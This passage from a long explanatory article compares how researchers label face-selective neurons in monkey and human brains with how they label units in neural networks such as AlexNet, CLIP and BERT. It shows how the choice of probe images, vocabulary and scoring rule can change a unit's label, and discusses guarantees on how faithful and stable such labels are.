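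Johannes Fahrenfort, a cognitive psychologist who was not involved in the study, told The Transmitter that showing the switch depends on faces is a clear advance. But he said the switch may reflect a change in how the brain organises the picture, or in what the monkey consciously experiences, rather than a move from detection to discrimination. Shi replied that these could describe the same event at different levels. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a spot, so their behaviour does not show when they noticed or recognised a face. The team hopes to train monkeys to report seeing a face, and Tsao predicts that the switch will occur when an animal sees an illusory face as a face.

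The cause of the switch is also uncertain. It happens later in AM than in ML, so signals returning from AM can't trigger it in ML. Shi and colleagues infer that connections within the patch are responsible, though Tsao told The Transmitter that they "don't have clinching evidence" yet. Many cells outside the face patches show a weaker version of the change for the objects they prefer, so face cells may be only the clearest case of a change that is common in this part of the brain.

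### Why feedforward networks lack the switch

AlexNet is a feedforward network, so signals pass only from each layer to the next. Each unit computes its activation once per image, from fixed weights. It therefore has no separate early and late responses to the same image, and its preferences cannot reverse during a response.

Neighbouring cells in the brain influence one another through recurrent connections. Shi and colleagues built a small recurrent model in which cells inhibit one another, and this was enough to reverse an axis. Roughly, a face that at first excites the whole patch most strongly also produces the most inhibition, so it may end up with the weakest response. But inhibition that depended only on total activity would not fully explain the switch, because it was not triggered by objects that excited the cells more than some faces did.

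AlexNet's features still predict a good part of the cells' responses in each period, but the network lacks the change from one axis to another. Tsao and colleagues argue that feedforward networks therefore cannot fully explain even the recognition of a clear, isolated face, a task many researchers thought they modelled adequately.

AlexNet's units are simpler to label than face cells because their tuning doesn't switch. A unit's label has to cover every image, but it doesn't have to specify a time. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told The Transmitter that researchers should give up strict definitions of tuning, in which a cell has one fixed response to a given stimulus. That definition still holds exactly in a feedforward network, where the only disagreement is about how to describe the fixed response in words.

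## Human face regions and face units in networks

Human brains also have areas that respond more to faces than to other objects. The best known is the fusiform face area, on the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the temporal lobe. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues named it in 1997. It contains far more cells than anyone can record one by one, so evidence for its label comes mostly from the combined activity of many cells.

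### How researchers find the region

Researchers locate a person's fusiform face area by scanning them with MRI while they look at pictures of faces and of other things, such as houses and cars. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which roughly follow the activity of nearby cells, in cubes of tissue a few millimetres wide. The fusiform face area consists of the cubes on the fusiform gyrus where the signal is reliably stronger for faces.

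The region therefore meets the response claim by definition, at least for the pictures that researchers used to find it. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* (Vinken, Sharma and Livingstone, 2025) provides a separate check, using scans of people looking at 700 photographs of natural scenes, most of which did not feature faces prominently. The posterior and anterior parts of the fusiform face area both responded most strongly to photographs with prominent faces, with *d*′ values of 2.78 and 2.72. If the responses follow bell curves of equal width, a random photograph with a prominent face has about a 97% chance of producing a stronger response than a random photograph without one. The comparison left out photographs of animals, and including them might have narrowed the gap.

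These values are high partly because the scanner averages over many thousands of cells, which cancels out much of their individual variation. The average also hides what each cell is doing, so the two made-up regions in the table would look identical in a scanner.

| | Response to faces | Response to objects |
|---|---|---|
| Region A: every cell | 6 | 3 |
| Region B: half of the cells | 12 | 0 |
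| Region B: the other half | 0 | 6 |
| Average for either region | 6 | 3 |

Suppose every cell in region A responds to both faces and objects, while in region B half the cells respond only to faces and half only to objects. The label "face area" is correct for both regions, but it doesn't specify how any particular cell responds. A label for a region is therefore a weaker claim than a label for one cell, and a few cells with other preferences don't refute it.

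The fusiform face area is one of several face areas in the human brain. Some of the others lie behind it, some nearer the front of the temporal lobe, and some in the frontal lobe. *Cortical face processing systems* (Yovel, Duchaine and Freiwald, 2024) describes the system as both modular and distributed, because each area is specialised but faces engage many of them.

### Expertise and information about other objects

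The main alternative to labelling the region "face" is the view that it helps people tell apart similar-looking members of any category they know well. Most people have much more practice at this with faces than with anything else, so comparing responses to faces and objects in a scanner would pick out the region whichever view is right. Isabel Gauthier, who developed this idea, found with colleagues that the region responded more to cars in car experts and more to birds in bird experts. They also trained people to tell apart invented figures called greebles, and the region's response to greebles increased. On this view, the response claim is true but the category claim is false.

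Some evidence favours the original label. A patient known as C.K. lost the ability to recognise most objects after a car accident but still recognised faces very well, so face recognition doesn't depend entirely on the system for recognising objects. The case doesn't show what the fusiform face area contributes. In 2020, researchers found that the area was active when people born blind felt a three-dimensional model of a face with their hands, a response that visual features can't explain.

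Another objection is that the region's activity contains information about things other than faces. Even if the average response to shoes and bottles is equally weak, the pattern across the region may differ enough for a computer program to tell which of them a person is looking at. Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, point out that the brain may not use all the information that a researcher can extract from it. The response claim and the use claim for network units differ in the same way, and testing whether the information is used requires changing the activity.

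### Stimulating the region

Doctors sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start. The same electrodes can record from the fusiform face area and pass a small current through it.

In 2012, doctors at Stanford reported on a 45-year-old man with two electrodes over the region. When they passed a current between these electrodes while he looked at someone, he said the person's face changed shape and its features drooped. This happened in all seven trials of this kind, but not in four trials without a current or in three with a current at nearby electrodes. He noticed only slight changes in a television and a balloon, but the doctors tested each only once. Each electrode covered roughly 500,000 neurons, so the result supports the use claim for a very large group of cells.

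Schalk and colleagues stimulated the region in another patient, who was looking at objects other than faces. The patient saw an illusory face on top of each object. According to Discover's *Facephenes*, the objects included an orange soccer ball and a featureless box. Stimulating nearby sites that responded most strongly to colour produced illusory rainbows instead. In both cases, the patient said the object itself looked the same.

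If the region's information about balls helped people see balls, disturbing the region should have changed how the ball looked. Schalk and colleagues conclude that some areas of the brain are involved in only one mental process. Their experiment is the best available answer to the objection that the region also carries other information, but it relies on a single patient's descriptions, which might miss small changes. Like steering in a network, stimulation also shows only what extra activity adds, not what a person would lose without the region.

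A site can respond strongly to faces without affecting face perception when stimulated. Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues (2014), in *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus Causes Different Effects*, tested ten patients and found that only stimulation on the right side of the brain changed how faces looked, although sites on the left were also strongly face-selective. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing in the human temporal cortex* describes a patient with three face-selective sites in the region. Stimulating one of them distorted his reflection in a mirror and a cartoon face on paper, and made him see a face when his eyes were closed. Stimulating the other two, a centimetre away, had no such effect. The experiment therefore supported the use claim at only one site, although the response claim held at all three.

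### Single neurons in the human fusiform gyrus

Laurent, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease in single neuron*, recorded from single neurons in two patients. One patient's electrodes were in the fusiform face area, on the outer side of the fusiform gyrus. The other patient's were on the inner side, where the fMRI signal is weaker for faces than for objects.

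The patients saw six pictures a second, and every fifth picture was a face. A neuron that responds equally to all the pictures fires in a rhythm of six cycles a second. If a neuron's activity also has a rhythm of 1.2 cycles a second, the rate at which faces appear, it must respond differently to faces.

| | Outer side (fusiform face area) | Inner side |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner signal for faces, compared with objects | Stronger | Weaker |
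| Neurons that responded to the pictures | 52 | 127 |
| Of those, neurons that responded differently to faces | 45 (87%) | 99 (78%) |
| Fired more for faces | 40 | 4 |
| Fired less for faces | 5 | 95 |

In both places, the scanner signal matched the responses of most face-selective neurons. This makes it more reasonable to infer how typical cells behave from a region's label, although each location was studied in only one patient, so the result may not hold for other people. The inference can still be wrong for an individual cell, since five of the 45 face-selective neurons in the fusiform face area fired less for faces.

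Laurent and colleagues call all of these neurons "face-selective", including those that fire less for faces. About a third of the face-selective neurons on the inner side showed little or no response to pictures in general, so faces apparently pushed their firing below its resting rate. Such a neuron carries information about faces, but it fails the response claim. A researcher who looked only at the pictures that excited it most would probably name it after something else. Similarly, a network unit that is active for everything except faces could help later layers find faces, but its top-activating images would contain no faces.

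### Illusory faces in human recordings

In the monkey recordings by Sharma and colleagues, face-selective sites responded to illusory faces mainly because of their separate parts. Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*, looked for responses to illusory faces in 44 patients with a total of 2,695 electrode contacts in the relevant part of the brain. They again showed six pictures a second, but every sixth picture was either a human face or an object that looked like one.

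Of the contacts that distinguished facelike objects from ordinary objects, 89% also distinguished human faces from ordinary objects. The remaining contacts had negligible responses. The response to facelike objects was much weaker than to human faces but began about as early. Cerrahoğlu and colleagues argue that this timing counts against the idea that higher areas first interpret the object as a face and then send that interpretation back.

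The results show that illusory and real faces engage the same areas, but not that the same neurons respond to both, because each 2-millimetre-long contact picks up the activity of many cells. They also don't settle whether the areas respond to the impression of a face or to features such as two round holes side by side. The monkey study separated these possibilities by rearranging the parts of each picture, whereas the human study compared only faces, facelike objects and ordinary objects. Cerrahoğlu and colleagues add that recent evidence suggests only humans see illusory faces in this sense, so results from monkeys may not apply.

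### Cells for particular people

The hippocampus and amygdala, which lie deeper in the temporal lobe and are important for memory, contain cells with much narrower responses. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a cell in one patient that responded to different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but hardly at all to other people, animals or buildings. Another cell responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Researchers now call these "concept cells".

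The response to a written name is strong evidence for the category claim, because the letters look nothing like the person. The exclusivity claim is much less secure. Suppose a patient would recognise 1,000 people and a cell responds to 2% of them, or 20 people. If researchers show the patient 50 of the 1,000, the cell will respond to one on average, and it may look like a cell for that person alone.

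*Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) investigated what such people might have in common. Across four experiments, the researchers recorded from 3,581 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus of 19 patients. In the main experiment, 12 patients saw ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities, and 1,577 neurons were active enough to analyse. The researchers counted a neuron as an "identity neuron" if its response differed significantly between celebrities and, for at least one of them, was at least two standard deviations above the neuron's average.

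This gave 155 identity neurons, of which 53 responded to one person and 102 to several, usually two or three. The first condition had a 5% significance threshold, so about 79 of the 1,577 neurons would pass it by chance. Some of those would fail the second condition. Chance could still account for a substantial part of the 155, but the total is much too high for chance to explain all of it.

Cao and colleagues tested whether the people who excited the same neuron looked alike, using a network trained to recognise faces. They arranged all 500 photographs on a map, placing photographs close together if the network responded to them similarly. For 42 of the 102 neurons that responded to several people, all of those people fell within one region of the map and shared a combination of features such as skin tone, eye shape and lip thickness. A neuron's region also predicted how it would respond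 to new faces, including those of strangers.

These neurons respond to faces within a limited area of the map, unlike monkey face cells with a preferred axis. An axis explained the responses of very few of these neurons.

Celebrities who look alike may also be related in other ways. Among the patients who rated both, ratings of how similar two people looked and how closely the patients associated them had an average correlation of 0.40. Cao and colleagues therefore used the ratings to separate visual similarity from association as explanations for why 62 neurons each responded to several people.

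| What the people who excited the neuron had in common | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Visual similarity only | 16 |
| Conceptual association only | 6 |
| Both | 21 |
| Neither | 19 |

Visual similarity seems to matter more than the name "concept cell" suggests. But some neurons did follow conceptual associations, and photographs of faces cannot show whether a neuron would also respond to a written name, so the results don't refute the earlier findings. The timing suggests both types have a role. Neurons that followed visual similarity responded after about 264 milliseconds, those that followed conceptual associations after 387, and those that responded to one person after 438. Cao and colleagues suggest that the visual neurons are an intermediate step between recognising features and remembering a particular person.

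A celebrity's name would be the wrong kind of label for some of these neurons. If a neuron responds to people with a certain combination of features, naming it after the one such person in the test reflects the choice of photographs more than what the neuron responds to.

### Units in CLIP that respond to pictures and words

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI compared some network units to the Halle Berry cell. They studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. One of its units responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man and images of the word "spider", which the network has in effect learned to read. Training could produce such a unit because a drawing of the hero and a picture of the word tend to have similar captions.

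The Spider-Man unit meets a stricter standard for the category claim than a unit that responds only to a red and blue costume. But it also responds to ordinary spiders, which makes the exclusivity claim harder to defend unless the label is broader, such as "things associated with spiders".

Goh and colleagues also found that written words could make CLIP misclassify objects. When they attached a piece of paper with the word "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This test does not measure how much any single unit contributes to the mistake.

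### Face units in networks that have learned nothing

CLIP's units acquired their responses through training, but units in untrained networks can also respond selectively to faces. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Baek and colleagues showed versions of AlexNet with random weights 200 faces and 200 images from each of several other categories, including hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They called a unit face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to every non-face category (*P* < 0.001 for each comparison). On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth convolutional layer, or about 0.6%, were face-selective.

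With so many units, some will pass by chance. Consider a unit that does not really respond more to faces than to chairs. To qualify by mistake, it has to pass the comparison with chairs. The threshold of 0.001 covers differences in both directions, so the chance of a mistake in favour of faces is at most 0.0005. Even if every unit in the layer were like this, the expected number of mistakes would be no more than

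0.0005 × 43,264 ≈ 22

The true number would be lower, because a unit must also pass the comparisons with the other categories. Chance in the choice of images can therefore explain at most about a tenth of the 250 units, even though the researchers did not correct the threshold for the number of units tested.

However, a unit can pass the threshold with only a small difference in response. With 200 images in each category, it passes a comparison if a random face activates it more than a random image from the other category about 60% of the time. Many of the units exceeded this minimum. Their average face selectivity was similar to that of face cells in monkeys, and in new sets of images they also responded more to faces than to other objects. They responded less to scrambled faces, so they were not just reacting to skin texture or separate facial features.

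Other categories had selective units too. In one count, researchers found 465 units selective for faces, 772 for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. When they tested the 1,000 ImageNet categories, they found selective units for 39, including a flower called gazania. Categories tended to have more selective units if their images produced activation patterns that were similar to each other and different from those of other categories (a correlation of 0.59). Among thousands of random combinations of visual features, some will happen to suit a category whose members look alike.

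The usual methods of naming units would not show that these units had learned nothing. Baek and colleagues generated images that strongly activated the units, and the images had a facelike arrangement. One method used an image generator trained on photographs, which might have favoured facelike results. But images built from blurred light and dark spots, weighted by the unit's response, also looked facelike.

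The untrained units satisfy the response claim and partly satisfy the category claim. They fail the use claim because nothing in the network has learned to use their activation as a sign of a face. The word "detector" suggests that the network uses a unit in this way, and selectivity alone doesn't establish that.

A separate classifier can still use the activations of face-selective units to detect faces. Baek and colleagues trained one to distinguish faces from other images, and it did almost as well with the 465 face-selective units as with all 43,264 units in the layer. It could also detect faces using only units selective for other categories, which again shows that units other than face units carry useful information about faces.

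Training changed the units in ways that a simple count would miss.

| Networks | Face-selective units | Average selectivity, compared with untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4,267 | |
| Trained on ImageNet categories without recognisable faces | 2,452 | Lower |
| Trained on the original ImageNet | 3,561 | Lower |
| Trained on ImageNet with faces as an extra category | 3,585 | Higher |

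The networks trained with the extra category had fewer face units than the untrained ones, but the separate classifier detected faces more accurately from the trained networks' activations. Baek and colleagues suggest that training strengthens the best units and removes weak ones. They propose a similar process in the brain, where random connections might provide some initial selectivity that experience then refines. This would fit evidence that monkeys raised without seeing faces do not develop normal face areas, although a random artificial network can show only that such a start is possible.

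### Removing units for faces and individuals

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, showed a network trained to recognise people the same 500 celebrity photographs that Cao and colleagues used. As in the human recordings, some units responded to one celebrity and others to several. The researchers switched off different groups of units, including these selective ones, and tested how well a separate classifier could identify people from the remaining activations.

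| Units switched off | Effect on identification |
|---|---|
| All that responded to one person | Similar to removing a random 10% of all units |
| All that responded to several people | Little change |
| Both groups | Similar to removing a random 30% of all units |
| A random 70% to 90% of all units | Identification failed |

No single group was essential, but removing both did more damage than removing either one, which suggests that each can partly make up for the loss of the other. The random comparisons would show whether the selective units matter more than average only if the selective and random groups were the same size. For example, if removing the units for one person had the same effect as removing a random 10% of the network, those units would be unusually important if they made up 2% of the network, but less important than average if they made up 20%.

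Wang and colleagues also found that units whose responses did not differ significantly between people could not be used to identify anyone, including people who were not in the original photographs. Together with the lesion results, this is good evidence that the selective units carry much of the information about identity. But the separate classifier only measures what information remains, so it doesn't show which units the network itself relies on for its answer.

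In 2022, Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained networks on both face and object recognition without building in any separation between the two. Removing the units that mattered most for faces mainly damaged face recognition, and removing those that mattered most for objects mainly damaged object recognition. Networks trained only on objects were poor at recognising faces, and networks trained only on faces were poor at recognising objects, so the two tasks seem to need partly different features. The researchers also found some separation for other visual categories.

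This offers a possible reason why the brain has a face area, since a system trained to do both tasks well may separate them without being instructed to. It supports labelling a group of units, much as stimulation supports labelling the fusiform face area, but it doesn't show that any unit in the group is a face detector. The group also has no location comparable to the brain region's, because the order of channels in an ordinary convolutional layer is arbitrary.

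### What a match between a network and a brain means

Researchers often compare a network and a brain by checking whether pictures that produce similar responses in one also do so in the other. In *Convergent evolution of face spaces*, Grossman, Gaziv and colleagues (2019) recorded from 61 patients with epilepsy and found 96 face-selective electrode contacts in 33 of them. Each patient saw one or two of three sets of ten faces. For each of the 45 pairs of faces in a set, the researchers calculated how much the response patterns across the contacts differed. They did the same for the units in each layer of a network trained to recognise people.

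The two lists of differences were correlated, but only for layers in the middle of the network. The correlation was significant for two of the sets, and the third, which had only 23 contacts, showed a similar but weaker trend. The middle layers respond differently to the same person seen from the front and from the side, whereas the final layers respond in mostly the same way to both views. Grossman and colleagues infer that the human areas represent what a face looks like more than who it belongs to. They did not show patients the same faces from other angles, so this conclusion depends on the match with the network.

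Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with the celebrity photographs. Recordings from one monkey's inferior temporal cortex best matched the middle and later layers of their network, while neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus best matched the last layers, as expected if those areas represent particular people.

Such matches don't show that individual units resemble individual cells. The table gives a made-up example in which two systems respond to three faces.

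| Face | System 1, first unit | System 1, second unit | System 2, first unit | System 2, second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In system 1, the distance between the responses to A and B is √(5² + 5²) = 7.07. In system 2, it is √(7² + 1²), also 7.07. The distance from C to A or B is 5 in both systems, so the systems match perfectly by this measure. But the units in system 1 look like detectors for A and B, while each unit in system 2 responds to two faces, as can happen when a layer is rotated.

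Grossman and colleagues looked for single units that behaved like single electrode contacts, and found seven whose responses to faces predicted a contact's responses. Images generated for two of these units emphasised an ear and an eye, seen from a particular angle. These are useful suggestions about what the contacts respond to. But each contact records from many cells and each face set had only ten faces, so "ear" or "eye" would need testing with new pictures before it could label either the contact or the unit.

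A network can also resemble the brain in its selective units, in which faces it treats as similar, or in what it can do, without resembling it in the other ways. Untrained networks have face units about as selective as monkey face cells, but when Grossman and colleagues gave their network random weights, its match with the human recordings almost disappeared. A network trained only to recognise objects matched the recordings in much the same way as the face network, although Dobs and colleagues found that such networks are poor at recognising faces.

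Researchers can still use a match to choose what to test next. If a network predicts that two faces will produce similar activity, or that removing some units will impair face recognition, they can look for the same effect in the brain without needing a label. In the study of natural scenes, Vinken and colleagues compared monkey cells with human brain areas by their responses to all 700 photographs, without sorting the photographs into categories. Recordings from the middle lateral face patch in monkeys corresponded best to the human fusiform face area, and recordings from a patch further forward corresponded best to a face area near the front of the human temporal lobe.

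## How the researcher's images and vocabulary change the label

To label a unit, researchers have to choose a set of probe images, a vocabulary of concepts, and a rule for scoring how well each concept matches the unit's activation. They usually make these choices before examining the network, and each choice can change the label even though the unit stays the same.

### One unit with several labels

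Suppose a unit responds only to pale round shapes. One researcher shows the network 1,000 photographs taken outdoors at night. The unit is active for 50 of them, which show 40 full moons and 10 white globe lamps. It is inactive for the rest, including 10 crescent moons and 20 lamps of other shapes. A second researcher shows it 1,000 photographs of kitchens. The unit is again active for 50, which show 35 white plates and 15 white onions, and it is inactive for 15 dark plates.

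Both researchers score words by IoU, which here is the number of photographs that activate the unit and fit the word, divided by the number that do at least one. In the night photographs, "moon" scores 40 / (50 + 10) = 0.67 and "lamp" scores 10 / (50 + 20) = 0.14. In the kitchen photographs, "plate" scores 35 / (50 + 15) = 0.54 and "onion" scores 15 / 50 = 0.30.

The researchers then replace their list of objects with a list of shapes. In each set, all 50 photographs that activate the unit show something round, but so do 20 other night photographs and 50 other kitchen photographs. "Round" therefore scores 50/70 = 0.71 on the night photographs and 50/100 = 0.50 on the kitchen photographs.

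| Vocabulary | Label from night photographs | Label from kitchen photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Objects: moon, lamp, plate, onion | Moon (0.67) | Plate (0.54) |
| Shapes: round, square, long | Round (0.71) | Round (0.50) |

With both lists combined, the label is "round" for the night images and "plate" for the kitchen images. Ranking the object words by recall instead of IoU also changes the second researcher's label from "plate" to "onion", because all 15 onions activate the unit but only 35 of the 50 plates do.

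Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, made labels more precise by building them from logical combinations of words. "Pale AND round" would score 50/50 = 1 in both probe sets. However, a program can find that combination only if its vocabulary includes both words.

### The same unit in different collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a case where labels depend on the probe set. BERT is a language model whose final layer turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, which the researchers treated as the activations of 768 units. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given unit. The table shows the results for unit 221 in three of the collections.

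| Collection | Sentences | Examples that strongly activated unit 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about the meaning of songs |
| Wikipedia passages used for question answering | 58,645 | Historical events, in sentences that begin with a date |
| Novels | 198,085 | People taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Someone who used only the Quora questions might have called this a song unit.

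To see how common the problem was, two people looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they had been chosen for strong activation or at random. Some sets came from random directions, which are random mixtures of all 768 units.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Sets in which both people found a pattern |
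|---|---|---|
| Single units | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% |

The patterns in the top-activating sentences were therefore mostly real, but they changed with the collection, and each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four. Unlike with AlexNet's channels, the patterns were no more common for BERT's units than for random directions. This fits the earlier explanation that single units are special where a nonlinear rule acts on each one, because no such rule acts on the individual numbers in BERT's final output.

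Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to differences between the collections of sentences. A simple classifier could identify the source collection of most sentences from their activations. The ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two collections. In the other 62%, all of one collection's top ten sentences activated the unit more than any sentence from the other collection did, so the other collection's top sentences were not near the top of the unit's full range.

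The patterns arose partly because BERT gives similar activations to sentences with similar content, so the sentences at one extreme of a collection are often close neighbours. They may share a topic even if the unit does not track that topic elsewhere. People's readiness to see patterns also contributed. One person found an average of 0.56 patterns per set, while another found 1.6.

Some of BERT's units did respond consistently to particular words. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Chance alone would produce such a trend in about one in 60 unit-word pairs. The trend appeared in 23% to 30% of pairs in any one collection, and in 1.9% of pairs in all four. If the collections were independent, chance would produce a trend in all four for about one pair in 13 million.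 The words with the most consistent trends were mainly common ones, such as "can", "is" and "were", which nobody would have guessed from the top ten sentences.

### Labels from two sets of photographs

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found a similar problem in a network that sorts photographs by scene. They applied Network Dissection to it twice, once with 19,733 images from the ADE20k collection and once with 10,103 from the Pascal collection. People had already marked objects and their parts in both collections. With each collection, 123 units had a label that passed the method's 0.04 threshold.

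| Unit | Label from ADE20k (IoU) | Label from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant (0.082) | Potted plant (0.194) |
| 318 | Computer (0.079) | TV monitor (0.251) |
| 257 | Tent (0.042) | Bus (0.279) |
| 239 | Pool table (0.069) | Horse (0.171) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count the first two pairs as similar and the last two as very different. The paper reports 60 units with very different labels in the main text and 69 in the appendix. Either figure is about half of the 123 units.

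Polysemantic units could produce this result if each collection revealed a different meaning. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only 7 of the 69 units passed the threshold for both of their labels. But the test can miss a second meaning. If a unit responds to horses and pool tables, "horse" will score poorly in a collection with few horses. The vocabularies also differ. ADE20k uses "autobus" where Pascal uses "bus", so "bus" may score zero on ADE20k even if a unit responds to buses.

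In a second experiment, the researchers kept the words the same and changed only the images. For each of 32 concepts, they trained one classifier on images from ADE20k and another on images from Pascal to recognise the concept from the network's activations. Each classifier defines a direction in activation space. Both classifiers generally worked well, but the two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The images alone can therefore change which direction seems to represent a concept.

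Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe set that resembles the network's training images. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the network's last layer on each probe set to reproduce the original network's answers. The retrained layer matched those answers for 75.7% of images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. This result is some reason to prefer "pool table" to "horse" for unit 239, but an IoU of 0.069 is weak support for either the response claim or the exclusivity claim.

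### Words in the vocabulary

A vocabulary usually contains what people happened to mark in existing images, which may not be what the network distinguishes. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how easily a simple classifier could learn the concepts in Network Dissection's vocabulary. On a measure where 100% is perfect, adjusted for how common each concept is, the median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they are meant to explain. For example, "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" were harder to learn than "bathroom". Part of the gap may arise because some concepts have few examples. Still, a network that recognises bathrooms better than toilets probably doesn't rely on a toilet detector to recognise bathrooms.

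In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the user choose the concepts. A trained model, rather than a person, marks where each concept appears in the images. The program then looks for the combination of up to three concepts that best matches a given range of a unit's activations. For the highest activations of 512 units in a scene classifier, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's markings and 0.070 with human markings. The method is thus about as good as human marking, but even labels that combine concepts overlap little with the regions that activate the units most.

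Users can also revise the vocabulary after seeing the labels, which helps if an important word was missing. But someone who keeps adding words until a label looks right is fitting the vocabulary to the probe set and needs new images to test the result.

### Labelling as a search for the most similar concept

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* expresses most labelling methods in one formula:

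*ĉ* = the concept *c* in *C* with the highest measured similarity to *f* on *D*

Here *f* is the unit, treated as a function that turns an image into an activation. Each concept *c* is a function that turns an image into the probability that the concept is present. The researcher's three choices are the vocabulary *C*, the probe set *D*, and the similarity measure, which is the scoring rule, such as accuracy or IoU.

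The paper compares this search to machine learning in reverse. Training looks for a network that matches a given concept, such as "cat", while labelling looks for a concept that matches a given part of a network. Both can overfit, because the chosen network or concept may match the available images by luck and do worse on others.

The paper's guarantee on faithfulness limits how much worse. It distinguishes the similarity measured on the probe set from the true similarity across all images of the kind that the probe set samples. Suppose that, for every word in the vocabulary, the two differ by at most *r*. If *c*\* is the word with the highest true similarity, then:

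1. The true similarity of the chosen word *ĉ* is at least its measured similarity minus *r*.
2. The measured similarity of *ĉ* is at least that of *c*\*, because *ĉ* won the search.
3. The measured similarity of *c*\* is at least its true similarity minus *r*.

The true similarity of *ĉ* is therefore within 2*r* of the best in the vocabulary. This holds with probability 1 − δ if the vocabulary is finite and the images are independent samples from the same source. When the scoring rule is accuracy and the probe set has *n* images,

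*r* = √( ln(2|*C*| / δ) / 2*n* )

where |*C*| is the number of words. For 10,000 images, Network Dissection's 1,197 concepts and δ = 0.05, *r* is 0.023, so the chosen word's accuracy is within 0.046 of the best. A vocabulary of 20,000 words increases this margin only to 0.052. Four times as many images would halve it.

Accuracy is a poor scoring rule for rarely active units. If a unit is active for 1% of images, a word that fits no image has an accuracy of 0.99. No word can score more than 0.01 higher, so the guarantee doesn't exclude this useless label. IoU is more informative, but its *r* depends only on the number of images that activate the unit or fit the word. If there are 100 of these among the 10,000, *r* is 0.23 and the guarantee allows a shortfall of 0.46. Rare concepts therefore need far larger probe sets.

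The guarantee also applies only to the image source and vocabulary the researcher chose. Enough night photographs would show that "moon" is close to the best object word on the list for the unit that responds to pale round shapes at night. The label could still be wrong for kitchens, and a word missing from the list could fit better.

### How often a label survives resampling

To measure stability, the researchers randomly draw a new set of images from the probe set, of the same size and with replacement, so some images repeat and others are left out. They label the unit again with the new set, repeat this 100 times, and record how often the unit gets each label. The table gives the results for Network Dissection and for CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match words with units.

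| Network | Average share won by the top label: Network Dissection | Average share won by the top label: CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 91.3% | 51.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% |

A single label from Network Dissection is therefore much less reliable for ConvNeXt-Base than for ViT-B/16. The paper proposes reporting a set of labels instead, starting with the most frequent and adding more until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. For ConvNeXt-Base, it took an average of seven labels to cover even 90% of the runs with Network Dissection.

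The paper gives a minimum probability that this set includes the right concept, under the further conditions that the concept is in the vocabulary and its true similarity exceeds every other word's by some margin Δ. The right concept is certain to win a run if *r* is at most Δ/2. With accuracy as the rule, 1,197 concepts and a margin of 0.02, limiting the chance of a wrong winner to 5% takes about 54,000 images. The calculation also treats the 100 runs as independent, but they all reuse the same original images, so an unrepresentative probe set can bias every run in the same way.

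A label can be stable and still be only the best match in a poor vocabulary. Resampling the night photographs would produce "moon" practically every time, even though the unit detects pale round shapes, because moons would nearly always far outnumber globe lamps. Network Dissection's results for vision transformers suggest that this happens in practice. Its labels for ViT-B/16 were the most stable in the table, but in tests by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, its labels for a vision transformer had a correlation of only 0.03 with the units' activations. The two studies may not have used the same units or settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

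### New images and rival labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends testing a label on images that weren't used to choose it. This catches labels that scored best by chance, such as the Wikipedia-based name "plank, casserole". But new images from the same source will lack the same kinds of scene. The label "moon", for example, would pass a test on new night photographs even though it would fail one on photographs of kitchens.

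A test therefore also needs images from a different source. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that using varied text makes the illusion in BERT less likely, and that units tied to predicting one particular word should behave more consistently. It concedes that a unit's highest activations, and so its top examples, could still all come from one kind of text.

Another control checks whether a different label would score as well. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* shuffles descriptions among features and scores the mismatched pairs as a baseline. If a feature's own description scores no better than one taken from another feature, the score is no evidence that the description is right.

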